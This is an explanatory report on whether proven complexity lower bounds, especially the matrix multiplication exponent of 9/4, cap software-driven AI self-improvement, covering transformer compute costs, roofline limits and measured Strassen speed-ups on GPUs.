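# Proven complexity lower bounds as ceilings on software-driven AI self-improvement

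## What would it mean for a lower bound to limit self-improvement?

Computational complexity theory studies how much work a problem takes, whichever method someone uses to solve it. Its central tool is the lower bound, a proof that every method of solving a problem within a stated model of computation requires at least a certain amount of some resource, such as arithmetic operations, data movement, memory or bits. Some researchers expect AI systems to improve the software that AI runs on, and to do so faster and faster. Because a lower bound covers methods that nobody has invented yet, it would also apply to any method these systems find within the same model, however capable they become.

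### The software feedback loop

AI could speed up its own development by writing better AI software, designing better chips, or building more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect the software feedback loop to start first, because it needs no new factories and its main delay is the three months or so it takes to train a new leading model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts almost everything except the hardware as software: the design of the network, the training algorithm, the data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that turns a model into an agent. A software intelligence explosion would occur if AI systems took over all of this research and progress then accelerated on a fixed stock of chips. Whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly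 new ideas get harder to find, which forecasters try to capture in growth models.

How far the loop could run is a separate question. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), with large uncertainty. They base this on a comparison with biology, not on a theorem. They assume that developers first reach top human ability with 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations) of training, and they estimate that a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore reduce training compute by five OOMs, and they think a further seven might be possible beyond the brain's efficiency.

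### Execution efficiency and learning efficiency

A trillionfold saving sounds like something that a lower bound might forbid. Whether one can depends on where the saving comes from.

Execution efficiency is how few resources a fixed computation uses on given hardware. An engineer who rewrites the code for a matrix product to produce the same numbers in half the time has doubled execution efficiency. Learning efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. A researcher who finds a network that reaches the same test score with half the training computation has doubled learning efficiency, even if the matrix products in the new network run no faster than before.

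The total computation needed to train a leading image recogniser to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to OpenAI figures that Forethought cites. Better networks and training methods can account for this drop without any single operation taking less computation.

Lower bounds apply most easily to execution. A proof about matrix products starts from two matrices and concerns how much computation it takes to multiply them, so it doesn't constrain a developer who finds a way to avoid the multiplication. Developers want matrix products only as a means to something else, such as a model that writes good code, and "writes good code" is too imprecise a statement to start a proof from.

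Much of the literature divides software progress differently. Forethought, for example, separates efficiency improvements, which do the same thing with less computing power, from capability improvements, which do something new or do the same thing better. It concedes that the border is fuzzy, because a company that trains more efficiently can use the saved computing power to train a larger and more capable model. Savings in execution and savings in learning can both make that larger model possible, but they differ in how much a proven lower bound could limit them.

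### How a proof can cover every method

Sorting is the textbook example. Har-Peled (2018), in *Lower Bounds*, a chapter of lecture notes, considers sorting algorithms whose only operation is comparing two items to learn which is larger. A list of n different items can be in any of n! orders (the product of all whole numbers up to n). A correct algorithm has to tell these orders apart because each needs a different rearrangement. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so an algorithm that makes at most h comparisons can follow at most 2ʰ different paths. Therefore 2ʰ must be at least n!, and h must be at least log₂(n!). For example, three items have six possible orders, but two comparisons can distinguish at most four, so any correct algorithm needs a third for some lists. For long lists, the minimum grows like n log n, somewhat faster than the length of the list.

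Har-Peled also presents the proof as a game between the algorithm and an opponent who has not yet settled on a list. Whenever the algorithm compares two items, the opponent gives whichever answer leaves more orders possible, so no comparison rules out more than half of the remaining orders. This holds however cleverly the algorithm chooses its comparisons.

For a million items, the formula gives a minimum of 18,488,885 comparisons. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 18,951,425. Headroom, the work a task now takes divided by the proven minimum, is therefore 1.025. No programmer, human or AI, can reduce merge sort's worst case by more than about 2.5 per cent if the program sorts by comparing items and we measure only the number of comparisons.

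Headroom is an upper limit on the possible speed-up. The achievable speed-up may be smaller, because the proven minimum may lie below the true one. For example, the counting argument shows that sorting 13 items takes at least 33 comparisons, but mathematicians have proved that 34 are necessary. That gap is trivial, but for other problems the best proven bound is little more than the time a computer needs to read its input. The calculated headroom is then enormous, mostly because nobody has proved a better bound.

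### What can weaken a ceiling

The sorting bound is proven, but programmers routinely avoid it. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can keep 101 counters, go through the list once, add one to the right counter for each mark, and then write the marks out in order, without ever comparing two marks. Har-Peled gives a similar example for the problem of deciding whether n numbers are all different. This also takes about n log n comparisons, but an algorithm that may round numbers and make random choices solves it in time proportional to n on average. The proofs are correct, but they apply to a model of computation that leaves out some of what real machines can do.

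Other lower bounds are conditional, meaning that they hold only if an unproved conjecture is true. Some of these depend on the 3SUM problem, which is to find one number in each of three sets of n numbers so that the first two add up to the third. A simple method takes about n² steps, and Har-Peled wrote in 2018 that computer scientists widely believed no substantially faster method existed. They had used that belief to derive other bounds. For example, finding three points on a common line must also take about n² steps if 3SUM does, because a faster method for the points would yield a faster method for 3SUM. Then *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The result removed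 the support for the bound on finding points on a line, but it didn't provide a faster way to find them, because the argument shows only that a faster method for the points would speed up 3SUM, not the reverse.

The saving was also very small. At n equal to one billion, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 cuts the work by less than 2 per cent, even if the new method has no overhead. Theorists usually describe how the amount of work grows and drop the constant factors, so a true statement about growth may make no difference at any size that fits in a computer. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, describes growth in this way. It is the smallest power of n, up to arbitrarily small margins, that describes how many operations it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. OpenAI first showed that ω is at most 9/4 in October 2026, but its argument did not include an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented*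 (2026), a study of the mathematics in that release, notes that the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) later supplied an explicit construction. In November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint that puts ω at exactly 9/4, a result that the company says it has formalised in the proof checker Lean. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, knew of no independent check by the end of that month, and points out that the theorem counts arithmetic operations, not running time.

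A worst-case bound doesn't stop software from doing better on the inputs it actually receives. Har-Peled's opponent picks the hardest list to sort, but real lists are often nearly in order already, and some sorting methods then finish in roughly n steps. Many bounds also concern exact answers, which neural networks often don't need. Engineers already round the numbers these networks use to 16 bits or fewer, and a slightly wrong product often doesn't change the next word the model produces.

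### What a transformer computes

Which lower bounds matter for AI depends on which operations take up the software's running time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens (words or parts of words). The network represents each token as a list of D numbers, and every layer multiplies that list by several weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers set during training. These numbers are the model's parameters.

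*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, includes an exercise that serves as an example. The model in it has 64 layers and D = 4,096. Each layer has four D-by-D attention matrices and three larger matrices that convert between lists of D numbers and lists of 4D numbers. In total, the model has about 17 billion parameters, a quarter of them in attention.

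The attention step brings in information from earlier in the text. For each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It scores the token's query against the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the scores into proportions, and adds up the earlier values in those proportions. Because the model matches each token with every earlier one, the computation this step requires grows with the square of the length of the text.

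The rest of the computation is easy to estimate. Multiplying a list by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per matrix entry, so running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it generates. Training takes more because the computer must also work backwards through the layers, calculating how the error would change with each matrix's weights and with each layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the layer below. Each calculation takes a product as large as the original one, so together they add 4 FLOP, giving the common estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. The example model needs about 35 billion FLOP to generate a token, and training it on ten trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks. For those models, the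 estimate includes only the parameters that the token uses.

Neither figure includes the work of matching queries with keys or adding up values. According to the textbook, this work in training is T/(8D) times the work on the weight matrices, where T is the number of tokens in the text. When D is 4,096, it is a quarter of the weight-matrix work at 8,192 tokens and equal to it at 32,768.

In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the computer can multiply thousands of token vectors by a matrix at once. Generating text, called decoding, happens one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. In the example model, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token at one byte per number.

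### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

A chip has a peak rate of arithmetic and a peak rate of fetching data from memory, called its memory bandwidth. A computation's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved from memory, determines which rate limits it. Instructors at ATPESC (2026), Argonne National Laboratory's training programme on extreme-scale computing, teach this as the roofline model, in which the attainable speed is the lower of the chip's peak FLOP per second and the arithmetic intensity times the memory bandwidth. The two limits are equal when the arithmetic intensity equals the chip's "machine balance", its peak arithmetic rate divided by its bandwidth.

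NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a 16-bit format and 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory, a balance of about 208 FLOP per byte. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives 298 FLOP per byte for the older H100.

One matrix in the example model is 4,096 by 16,384, so it has 67 million entries and fills 134 million bytes at two bytes each. The Rubin GPU needs 7 microseconds to read it. Multiplying it by one token's vector takes 134 million FLOP, which the chip could do in 0.03 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. If the chip processes 200 tokens together, it does 200 times the arithmetic but still reads the matrix only once, and it finishes in a little over 7 microseconds. Arithmetic becomes the slower part only beyond about 220 tokens. A lower bound on the number of operations therefore matters for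 training, where thousands of tokens share each reading of the weights, but hardly matters for decoding for a single user.

The roofline gives a minimum time for one algorithm on one chip, and another algorithm might move fewer bytes. According to the textbook, H100 and B200 chips usually reach 80 to 85 per cent of their advertised peak on large matrix products, so perfect code for the current algorithms would run only about 1.2 times as fast.

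### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a program reduces the total running time only in proportion to that part's share of it. The idea behind Amdahl's law first appeared in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967), in an argument about computers with many processors. If a part takes a share s of the running time, removing it entirely speeds up the whole program by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). More often, the part is only made k times faster, which speeds up the whole program by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/k).

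When the example model trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, the matching step of attention takes a quarter as much computation as the work done with the weights, and so a fifth of the total. Eliminating that step's computation entirely would make training 1.25 times as fast. On texts of 32,768 tokens, the step takes half of the total, so a faster method for it could at most double training speed.

The law also means that a lower bound on one part limits the speed-up of the whole program. If a part accounts for a share p of the computation and has headroom h, the whole program cannot speed up by more than a factor of h/p, even if every other part took no computation. If weight products make up 80 per cent of the computation and have headroom of 1.2, the limit is a factor of 1.5. This ceiling holds only while the program still has to compute those products. A developer who gets the same ability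 out of a model half the size, trained on the same text, roughly halves the work spent on weight products without computing any product more efficiently.

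## How many operations must a matrix product take?

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is multiplication by weight matrices, so it makes sense to work out the ceiling on matrix multiplication first. The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product by multiplying the numbers in a row of one matrix by those in a column of the other and adding the results. For two n-by-n matrices, that takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in total, and almost as many additions. Any method has to write down n² entries, so ω, the exponent of n for the fastest possible method, lies between 2 and 3, but for more than fifty years nobody knew its exact value.

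### Seven products instead of eight

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent below 3. Cut each of the matrices A and B into four quarters, so that A₁₂, for example, is the top right quarter of A. The schoolbook method multiplies eight pairs of quarters. Strassen's method multiplies only seven:

- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
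- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the four quarters of the product C:

- C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
- C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
- C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
- C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆

In C₁₂, for example, M₃ contributes A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂, and M₅ contributes A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. The A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel, leaving the schoolbook answer, A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂.

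In every product, the factor from A is to the left of the factor from B. The formulas therefore still work when the quarters are matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A program can compute each of the seven products the same way, by cutting its two factors into quarters, and so on down to single numbers. Every doubling of n multiplies the number of products by seven instead of eight, so matrices with n = 2ᵏ take 7ᵏ products, which equals n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.81. Dumas and Pan (2016) still call it surprising that the exponent is below 3.

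The method needs 18 additions or subtractions of quarters at each step. Adding two quarters takes only one operation per entry, far less than multiplying them, so the additions don't change the exponent, but they do matter at practical sizes. For n = 4,096, twelve rounds of halving reduce the number of products from 68.7 billion to 13.8 billion, a factor of five. If the program stops halving at 8-by-8 blocks, where the schoolbook method takes fewer operations than another halving would, it performs 54 billion operations in total, compared with 137 billion for the schoolbook method alone, a factor of only 2.5.

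The same recursion works for any block size. If a scheme of this kind multiplies m-by-m matrices with r products, then ω is at most log r / log m. A scheme for 16-by-16 matrices with 512 products would show that ω is at most 9/4. The schoolbook method takes 4,096 products at that size, and Strassen's takes 2,401.

### How polynomials brought the exponent down to 9/4

Later researchers lowered the exponent in ever smaller steps, and many hoped to reach 2. In 2021, Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* reported a new record and added that the method behind it, which researchers had used for decades, was reaching its limit. By 2025 the record was 2.371339. Zhou (2026) dates the later steps in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*. A team using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, reached 2.371177 in August 2026. For n = 4,096, that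 improvement reduces the number of operations by about 0.1 per cent if the constant factors stay the same. OpenAI then went below 2.258 in September and reached 9/4 in October, by a route that starts from multiplying polynomials.

A small example that goes back to Strassen shows the principle. Suppose a program must multiply each of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, by a number z, and must also compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. The schoolbook method takes six multiplications, but four are enough if small errors in the products with z are acceptable. The program picks a tiny number ε and computes x₁(z + εy₁), x₂(z + εy₂), x₃(z + εy₃) and (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)z. The first three products are nearly x₁z, x₂z and x₃z. Adding them, subtracting the fourth and dividing by ε gives exactly x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃.

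Scaling by a constant such as ε doesn't count as a multiplication here, because when the entries are large blocks, it takes as little work as an addition. A program can also remove the small error by treating ε as a symbol and tracking its powers. This extra work grows too slowly to affect the exponent.

Both jobs are small matrix products. One multiplies a column by a single number, and the other multiplies a row by a column. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such jobs even though they share an input. If N multiplications complete all the jobs, and the schoolbook method would take V in total, then N is at least V to the power ω/3. (For a single n-by-n product, N = n^ω and V = n³, so the two sides are equal, apart from factors that don't affect the exponent.) Setting N = 4 and V = 6 gives ω < 2.3212, already below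 the August record.

The number of multiplications can be reduced further for polynomials. The product of a polynomial with a coefficients and one with b coefficients has a + b − 1 coefficients, and the schoolbook method takes ab multiplications to find them. Interpolation instead evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, using only additions and multiplications by constants. It then multiplies the two values at each point and finds the one polynomial with a + b − 1 coefficients that passes through the results. Not counting multiplications by constants, two polynomials with 1,000 coefficients each take 1,999 multiplications this way instead of a million.

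A polynomial product isn't a matrix product, so the question is how much matrix multiplication one can get out of it. Let P(a, b) be, roughly, the largest schoolbook cost of the matrix products that one polynomial product with a and b coefficients can perform, averaged over many copies. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, set out the conversions that make P large:

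- If one polynomial has a single coefficient, the job is to multiply a list by a number. That is already a matrix product, and P(1, b) = b.
- Two products of the same polynomial f with polynomials of length b can do the work of one product with length b + 1 and one with length b − 1. Each further coefficient therefore adds no more to P than the one before it.
- One product of f with a long polynomial can do three shorter jobs.

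The three-for-one conversion is the least obvious. It starts with a polynomial g that has 3b + a − 1 coefficients, divided into a middle block of a + b − 1 and an outer block of b on each side. The product of f and g has 3b + 2a − 2 coefficients, which divide into blocks of a + b − 1, b and a + b − 1. Each outer block of the result contains the product of f with an outer block of g, plus interference from g's middle block. If g's middle block is multiplied by ε and the middle block of the result is divided by ε, the interference vanishes as ε approaches 0. The outer blocks then give two products of length b, and the middle block gives a third computation of the same size, in which an input and the output have switched places. When a and b are equal, P(a, 4a − 1) is therefore at least 3P(a, a).

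These facts set a minimum rate at which P must grow. Suppose P follows a smooth power law, so that lengthening both polynomials by 1 per cent raises it by s per cent. By symmetry, lengthening only one of them by 1 per cent raises P by s/2 per cent. Each further coefficient adds no more to P than the one before it, so making one polynomial four times as long, an increase of 300 per cent, raises P by at most 150s per cent. By the three-for-one conversion, P at least triples, a rise of 200 per cent. Therefore 150s is at least 200, and s is at least 4/3. Doğan and colleagues reach the same exponent without assuming smooth growth.

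About 2a multiplications can thus do matrix products that take about a^(4/3) multiplications by the schoolbook method. The schoolbook method uses n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, so about n^(9/4) are enough.

The exponent approaches 9/4 only for enormous matrices. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (Vrana and Zuiddam, 2026) gives a bound from one version of the proof of 9/4 times log(2a − 1) / log a for each value of a, using matrices with at least a⁸ rows. Beating Strassen's exponent requires an a of at least 15, which means more than two billion rows. Beating the August record requires an a of about 390,000 and more than 10⁴⁴ rows.

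Amanov and colleagues also proved that no chain of the same conversions gets below 9/4, whether the conversions are side by side or nested inside one another, and however the roles of inputs and output are exchanged. Their result left open whether a different method could.

### Why no method can beat 9/4

Until November 2026, lower bounds had hardly improved. Maier cites Markus Bläser's bound of about 2.5n² multiplications, which improves on n² only by a constant factor, so the exponent ω could still be 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that ω equals 2. Aaronson saw no strong argument either way, and had expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be almost as hard as proving that P ≠ NP, the field's central open question.

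OpenAI released that proof on 24 November, in the preprint *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*. Its central idea is to assign each computation a weight. The proof places the input matrices A and B and their product at three points in space. A and B share one index, because the columns of A match the rows of B. The product shares its row index with A and its column index with B. An index with n possible values adds log n times the distance between the two matrices that share it to the weight. A collection of r separate multiplications of numbers works like a single index with r values that all three matrices share, so its weight is log r times a constant that depends on where the points are. If r multiplications are enough to compute the matrix product, the weight of the matrix product can't exceed the weight of those multiplications.

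The bound this proves depends on the shape of the space. In a flat plane, a bit shared by all three points has a weight of half the perimeter of the triangle they form. The three indices of the matrix product have a total weight of log n times the whole perimeter, so r must be at least n², which was already known. OpenAI used a tripod, a space made of three arms of length 1 that meet at a centre, with one matrix at the tip of each arm. Any two tips are 2 apart, since the path between them runs through the centre, so the three indices have a total weight of 6 log n. According to Zhou, a bit shared by all three tips has a weight of 8/3. Therefore 6 log n is at most (8/3) log r, and r is at least n^(9/4).

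Proving that no algorithm can use fewer operations than these is the difficult part. Maier describes a proof by contradiction that concerns a task seemingly unrelated to matrices, testing whether all the words in a list are different. A tensor network, which is a diagram that combines small tables of numbers, can do this even if each node handles at most three bits, for example by sorting the list and then comparing neighbours. OpenAI proved separately that the computation such a network needs per bit of input must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the word length, even if the network tests many lists at once and shares work between them.

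OpenAI showed that an algorithm for matrix products with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to compress the distinctness networks, and then compress them again, until they fell below their proven minimum. Since that is impossible, no such algorithm exists. Unlike the conditional bounds based on 3SUM, this bound is unconditional, because OpenAI also proved the minimum for the distinctness networks.

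### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to arithmetic circuits, which start from the entries of the two matrices and some constants and combine them step by step with ordinary arithmetic. The outputs must exactly equal the entries of the product for every input. The result holds over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the real numbers or the remainders after division by a prime.

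According to Maier, OpenAI's Lean formalization covers circuits that add, subtract and multiply, counting each operation as one unit. Its theorem states that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field, and it also includes exact exponents for rectangular matrices. On 5 December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, by Go Check Yourself, reported an independent rebuild of all 592 modules, which passed two separate checking programs.

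OpenAI's preprint goes further by allowing circuits to divide and by giving a bound for every size from n = 2 upwards. At least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are necessary, even if additions are not counted.

Theorems about growth usually have no consequences for any particular size, but this one does because of Strassen's recursion. Strassen's scheme is bilinear, meaning that it only multiplies combinations of entries from A by combinations of entries from B. If a bilinear scheme multiplied 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with fewer than 4,096^(9/4) products, using it recursively would push the exponent below 9/4, which the theorem rules out. The same argument works at every size, so bilinear schemes need at least n^(9/4) products, with no hidden constant. A general circuit can also multiply two entries of the same matrix, but a standard conversion turns any such circuit into a bilinear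 scheme with at most twice as many products, so the bound for general circuits is half as high.

Like many lower bounds, the theorem doesn't cover approximate answers or inputs with a helpful structure, such as matrices that are mostly zeros. It also doesn't cover programs that pack several short numbers into one machine word. It treats both matrices as new inputs, but a deployed language model multiplies by the same weights billions of times. The theorem doesn't limit how much computation a program might save by analysing those weights in advance.

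### The headroom at practical sizes

The previous section's example model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. When it processes 4,096 tokens together, each of its attention matrices is multiplied by another 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Since 4,096 is 2¹², the schoolbook method takes 2³⁶ multiplications, about 69 billion. The new floor is 2²⁷/2, or 2²⁶, about 67 million. The headroom is a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

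Bläser's bound already showed that at least about 42 million multiplications are needed, which leaves a headroom of about 1,640. The new theorem settled a fifty-year-old question, but at this size it lowers the ceiling on possible savings by a factor of only 1.6. For matrices with fewer than 625 rows it doesn't lower the ceiling, because 2.5n² is then larger than n^(9/4)/2. The schoolbook method's headroom is 2n^(3/4) under the new bound and n/2.5 under Bläser's, so the ratio between them grows slowly with n.

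| Rows and columns | Schoolbook method, Bläser's floor | Schoolbook method, new floor | Strassen's method, new floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 410 | 362 | 95 |
| 4,096 | 1,638 | 1,024 | 206 |
| 16,384 | 6,554 | 2,896 | 447 |

*Headroom in multiplications for square matrices, calculated from the formulas in the text.*

These figures count only multiplications. Counting every FLOP raises the headroom at n = 4,096 to about 2,048, because the schoolbook method performs about one addition per multiplication while the floor includes no additions. The increase comes from this weaker bound and is not evidence of more room for improvement.

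The true minimum may be well above the lower bound at any of these sizes. For 2-by-2 matrices, the formula n^(9/4)/2 gives 2.4, which means at least three multiplications, but mathematicians have known since 1971 that seven are necessary. At n = 4,096, the true minimum is between 67 million multiplications and the 13.8 billion that Strassen's method uses, though more recent schemes lower the upper figure a little. No known algorithm comes near the lower bound, and the constructions that reach exponents close to 9/4 need matrices far larger than any computer could store. The next section covers how much of the gap real chips can use.

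### Products with one short side

Transformers multiply many matrices that aren't square. One of the example model's weight matrices has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, and the number of tokens it multiplies at once ranges from one to many thousands.

*Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (Uznański, 2026) extended the October method to rectangular matrices, and Zhou gives the exact exponents that followed from the November lower bounds. When an n × nᵏ matrix is multiplied by an nᵏ × n matrix, the exponent is 2 if k is at most 1/2. The product then takes about as many operations as it has entries, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. If k is between 1/2 and 1, the exponent is 1 + k + 1/(4k), which rises from 2 to 9/4 as the matrices become square. Amanov and colleagues note that before September 2026, researchers had shown an exponent of 2 only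 for k up to about 0.32.

The formula holds whichever of the three dimensions is the short one, so it also applies to multiplying a square weight matrix by a small batch of tokens, where the number of tokens is the short dimension. For n = 4,096, whose square root is 64, a bilinear scheme needs at least 2²⁴ products (about 17 million) for any batch of 1 to 64 tokens. The schoolbook method takes 2²⁴ products per token, so its headroom in this range equals the number of tokens.

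Beyond 64 tokens the headroom grows more slowly, reaching 338 at 1,024 tokens and 512 at 4,096 tokens. The 512 is half the headroom of 1,024 given earlier, because the floor for bilinear schemes is twice as high. For the larger matrix, with 16,384 columns, Zhou's general formula gives a headroom of about 690 at 4,096 tokens.

A better algorithm could therefore save the most arithmetic in training, which pushes thousands of tokens through each matrix at once. When a model generates text for a single user, the headroom is 1, so no bilinear scheme can use fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method.

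## How much of the possible saving in matrix products can real chips use?

In theory, the schoolbook method has a headroom of 1,024 for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, but the methods with the best exponents don't help at this size. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood, 2026) explains that the record-setting methods since 1979 generally need unreasonable numerical precision or have constant factors too large for practical use. The newer polynomial methods need matrices too large for any computer to store. Engineers who want fewer multiplications on existing chips therefore use Strassen's method or a close variant.

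### Why programs stop after one or two steps

One step of Strassen's method replaces eight half-size products with seven, so it can make a matrix product at most 8/7, or 1.14, times as fast. Two steps replace 64 smaller products with 49, which raises the limit to 64/49, or 1.31. At n = 4,096, the full recursion has twelve steps, but on a GPU, going beyond two rarely makes the product any faster.

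Part of the reason is that GPUs multiply matrices in tensor cores, circuits wired for the schoolbook method on small blocks. Software can't change the method inside those blocks, only how it splits a large product into them. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's standard matrix library, cuBLAS, computes results on the B200 chip in tiles of 256 by 256. Halving 4,096 by 4,096 matrices down to that size takes four steps, so a program that stopped there would be at most 1.7 times as fast as the schoolbook method, even if the extra additions took no time.

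The additions take time, because slower general-purpose units have to add the blocks before the tensor cores can multiply them. The chip also has to read the blocks from memory and write the sums back. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, calculate when one step saves time overall. For n-by-n matrices, the step saves an eighth of the schoolbook method's 2n³ operations. But their program has to move 6.5n² numbers, because it reads both inputs, writes seven quarter-size sums for each input, and writes the result. The step saves time only if n is more than 26 times the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to move one number.

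That threshold varies widely between chips. NVIDIA's H20, whose arithmetic is slow relative to its memory, does 148 × 10¹² FLOP per second in a 16-bit format and moves 4 × 10¹² bytes per second, so one step saves time from about n = 1,900. The threshold for the B200 is about 14,600, given a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026) and a bandwidth of 8 × 10¹² bytes per second (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). At n = 16,384, the formula predicts a speed-up of 1.12 on the H20 but only 1.01 on the B200.

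The weights of a deployed model don't change, so a program can add up their blocks once, in advance. This lowers the B200's threshold to about 8,400, but the stored sums take 75 per cent more memory than the weights.

### Measured speed-ups

The measured gains have changed little in eight years. Huang, Yu and van de Geijn (2018), in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs*, used 32-bit numbers on a V100. One step of Strassen's algorithm was faster than cuBLAS from n = 1,536, and two steps were faster than cuBLAS from n = 7,680. Jangda (2026), in *Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels*, presented a compiler that generates code for Strassen-like methods and overlaps memory traffic with arithmetic. Its code made matrix products in several language models up to 16 per cent faster.

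Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, multiplied matrices of 8-bit integers on an H20, using batches of 8,192 tokens and layers from models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Speed depended heavily on the code. In their first attempt, on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the one-step version took two to three times as long as the schoolbook method, and the two-step version took 28 times as long. After they rewrote the code, both versions were faster than the schoolbook method.

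| Chip | Number format | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from counting products | any | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| V100 (2018) | 32-bit | up to 1.11 | up to 1.19 |
| A100 and H200 (2026) | 32-bit and 16-bit | up to 1.12 | up to 1.22 |
| H20 (2026) | 8-bit integers | 1.09–1.12 | 1.16–1.23 |

*Speed relative to the schoolbook method, as Huang, Jangda and Xie and their colleagues measured it.*

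Averages over many sizes are lower than these peaks. Zhu and colleagues tested 960 products with shapes from three large models and between 512 and 20,480 tokens. Their system chooses a method for each product and uses the schoolbook method when no other would be faster. On average, it was 7.5 per cent faster than cuBLAS on the H20 with 16-bit numbers and 11.8 per cent faster on an A100 with 32-bit numbers. In a separate test on square matrices, one step of Strassen's method gained between 3 and 17 per cent. The top of that range is above the 14.3 per cent that one step can give, so some of the gain must have come from other differences between the programs.

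The effect on a whole system is smaller still. When Xie and colleagues added their one-step version to SGLang, a program for serving language models, throughput rose by 1.2 to 5.6 per cent over SGLang's own 8-bit code. Generating text for a single user gets no faster, because memory speed limits it.

### What rounding does to the answer

Strassen's method relies on unwanted terms cancelling, and they don't cancel completely if the chip has rounded the intermediate numbers. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) models this for 8-bit floating-point numbers. It proves that the predicted error of any seven-product method is at least 5/3 that of the schoolbook method, and exactly twice for Strassen's original formulas. The factor applies at every recursive step, so two steps multiply the error by at least about 2.8, and by 4 with Strassen's formulas. The proof assumes that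 rounding errors behave like independent noise, which is only roughly true for real data.

The effect on a language model can be severe. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the same team ran two steps of Strassen's method in 8-bit floating point inside a model with 14 billion parameters. The model's score on a set of science questions fell from 35 to 19 per cent. Two corrections brought the score back to about its old level, but a trace of one token could still remain in another token's result, because each row of the input matrix belongs to one token and Strassen's method adds rows together. When the researchers processed two users' requests in one batch and changed only the second, the answer to the first changed in 40 to 52 per cent of cases.

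Xie and colleagues also proved a small lower bound. If none of a scheme's products carries information from later rows into the results for earlier ones, the scheme needs as many products as the schoolbook method. So a program can save multiplications only by mixing the tokens and then cancelling the mixture exactly.

Integers cancel exactly as long as the sums fit into the available bits. An 8-bit integer can be as large as 127, but the inputs must stay within 63 for one step and 31 for two, so each step loses one bit of precision. With some further adjustments, the one-step version matched or beat the quality of the ordinary 8-bit floating-point code on all four models tested. In a 4-bit format, one step would limit the inputs to whole numbers from −3 to 3.

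### Better small schemes

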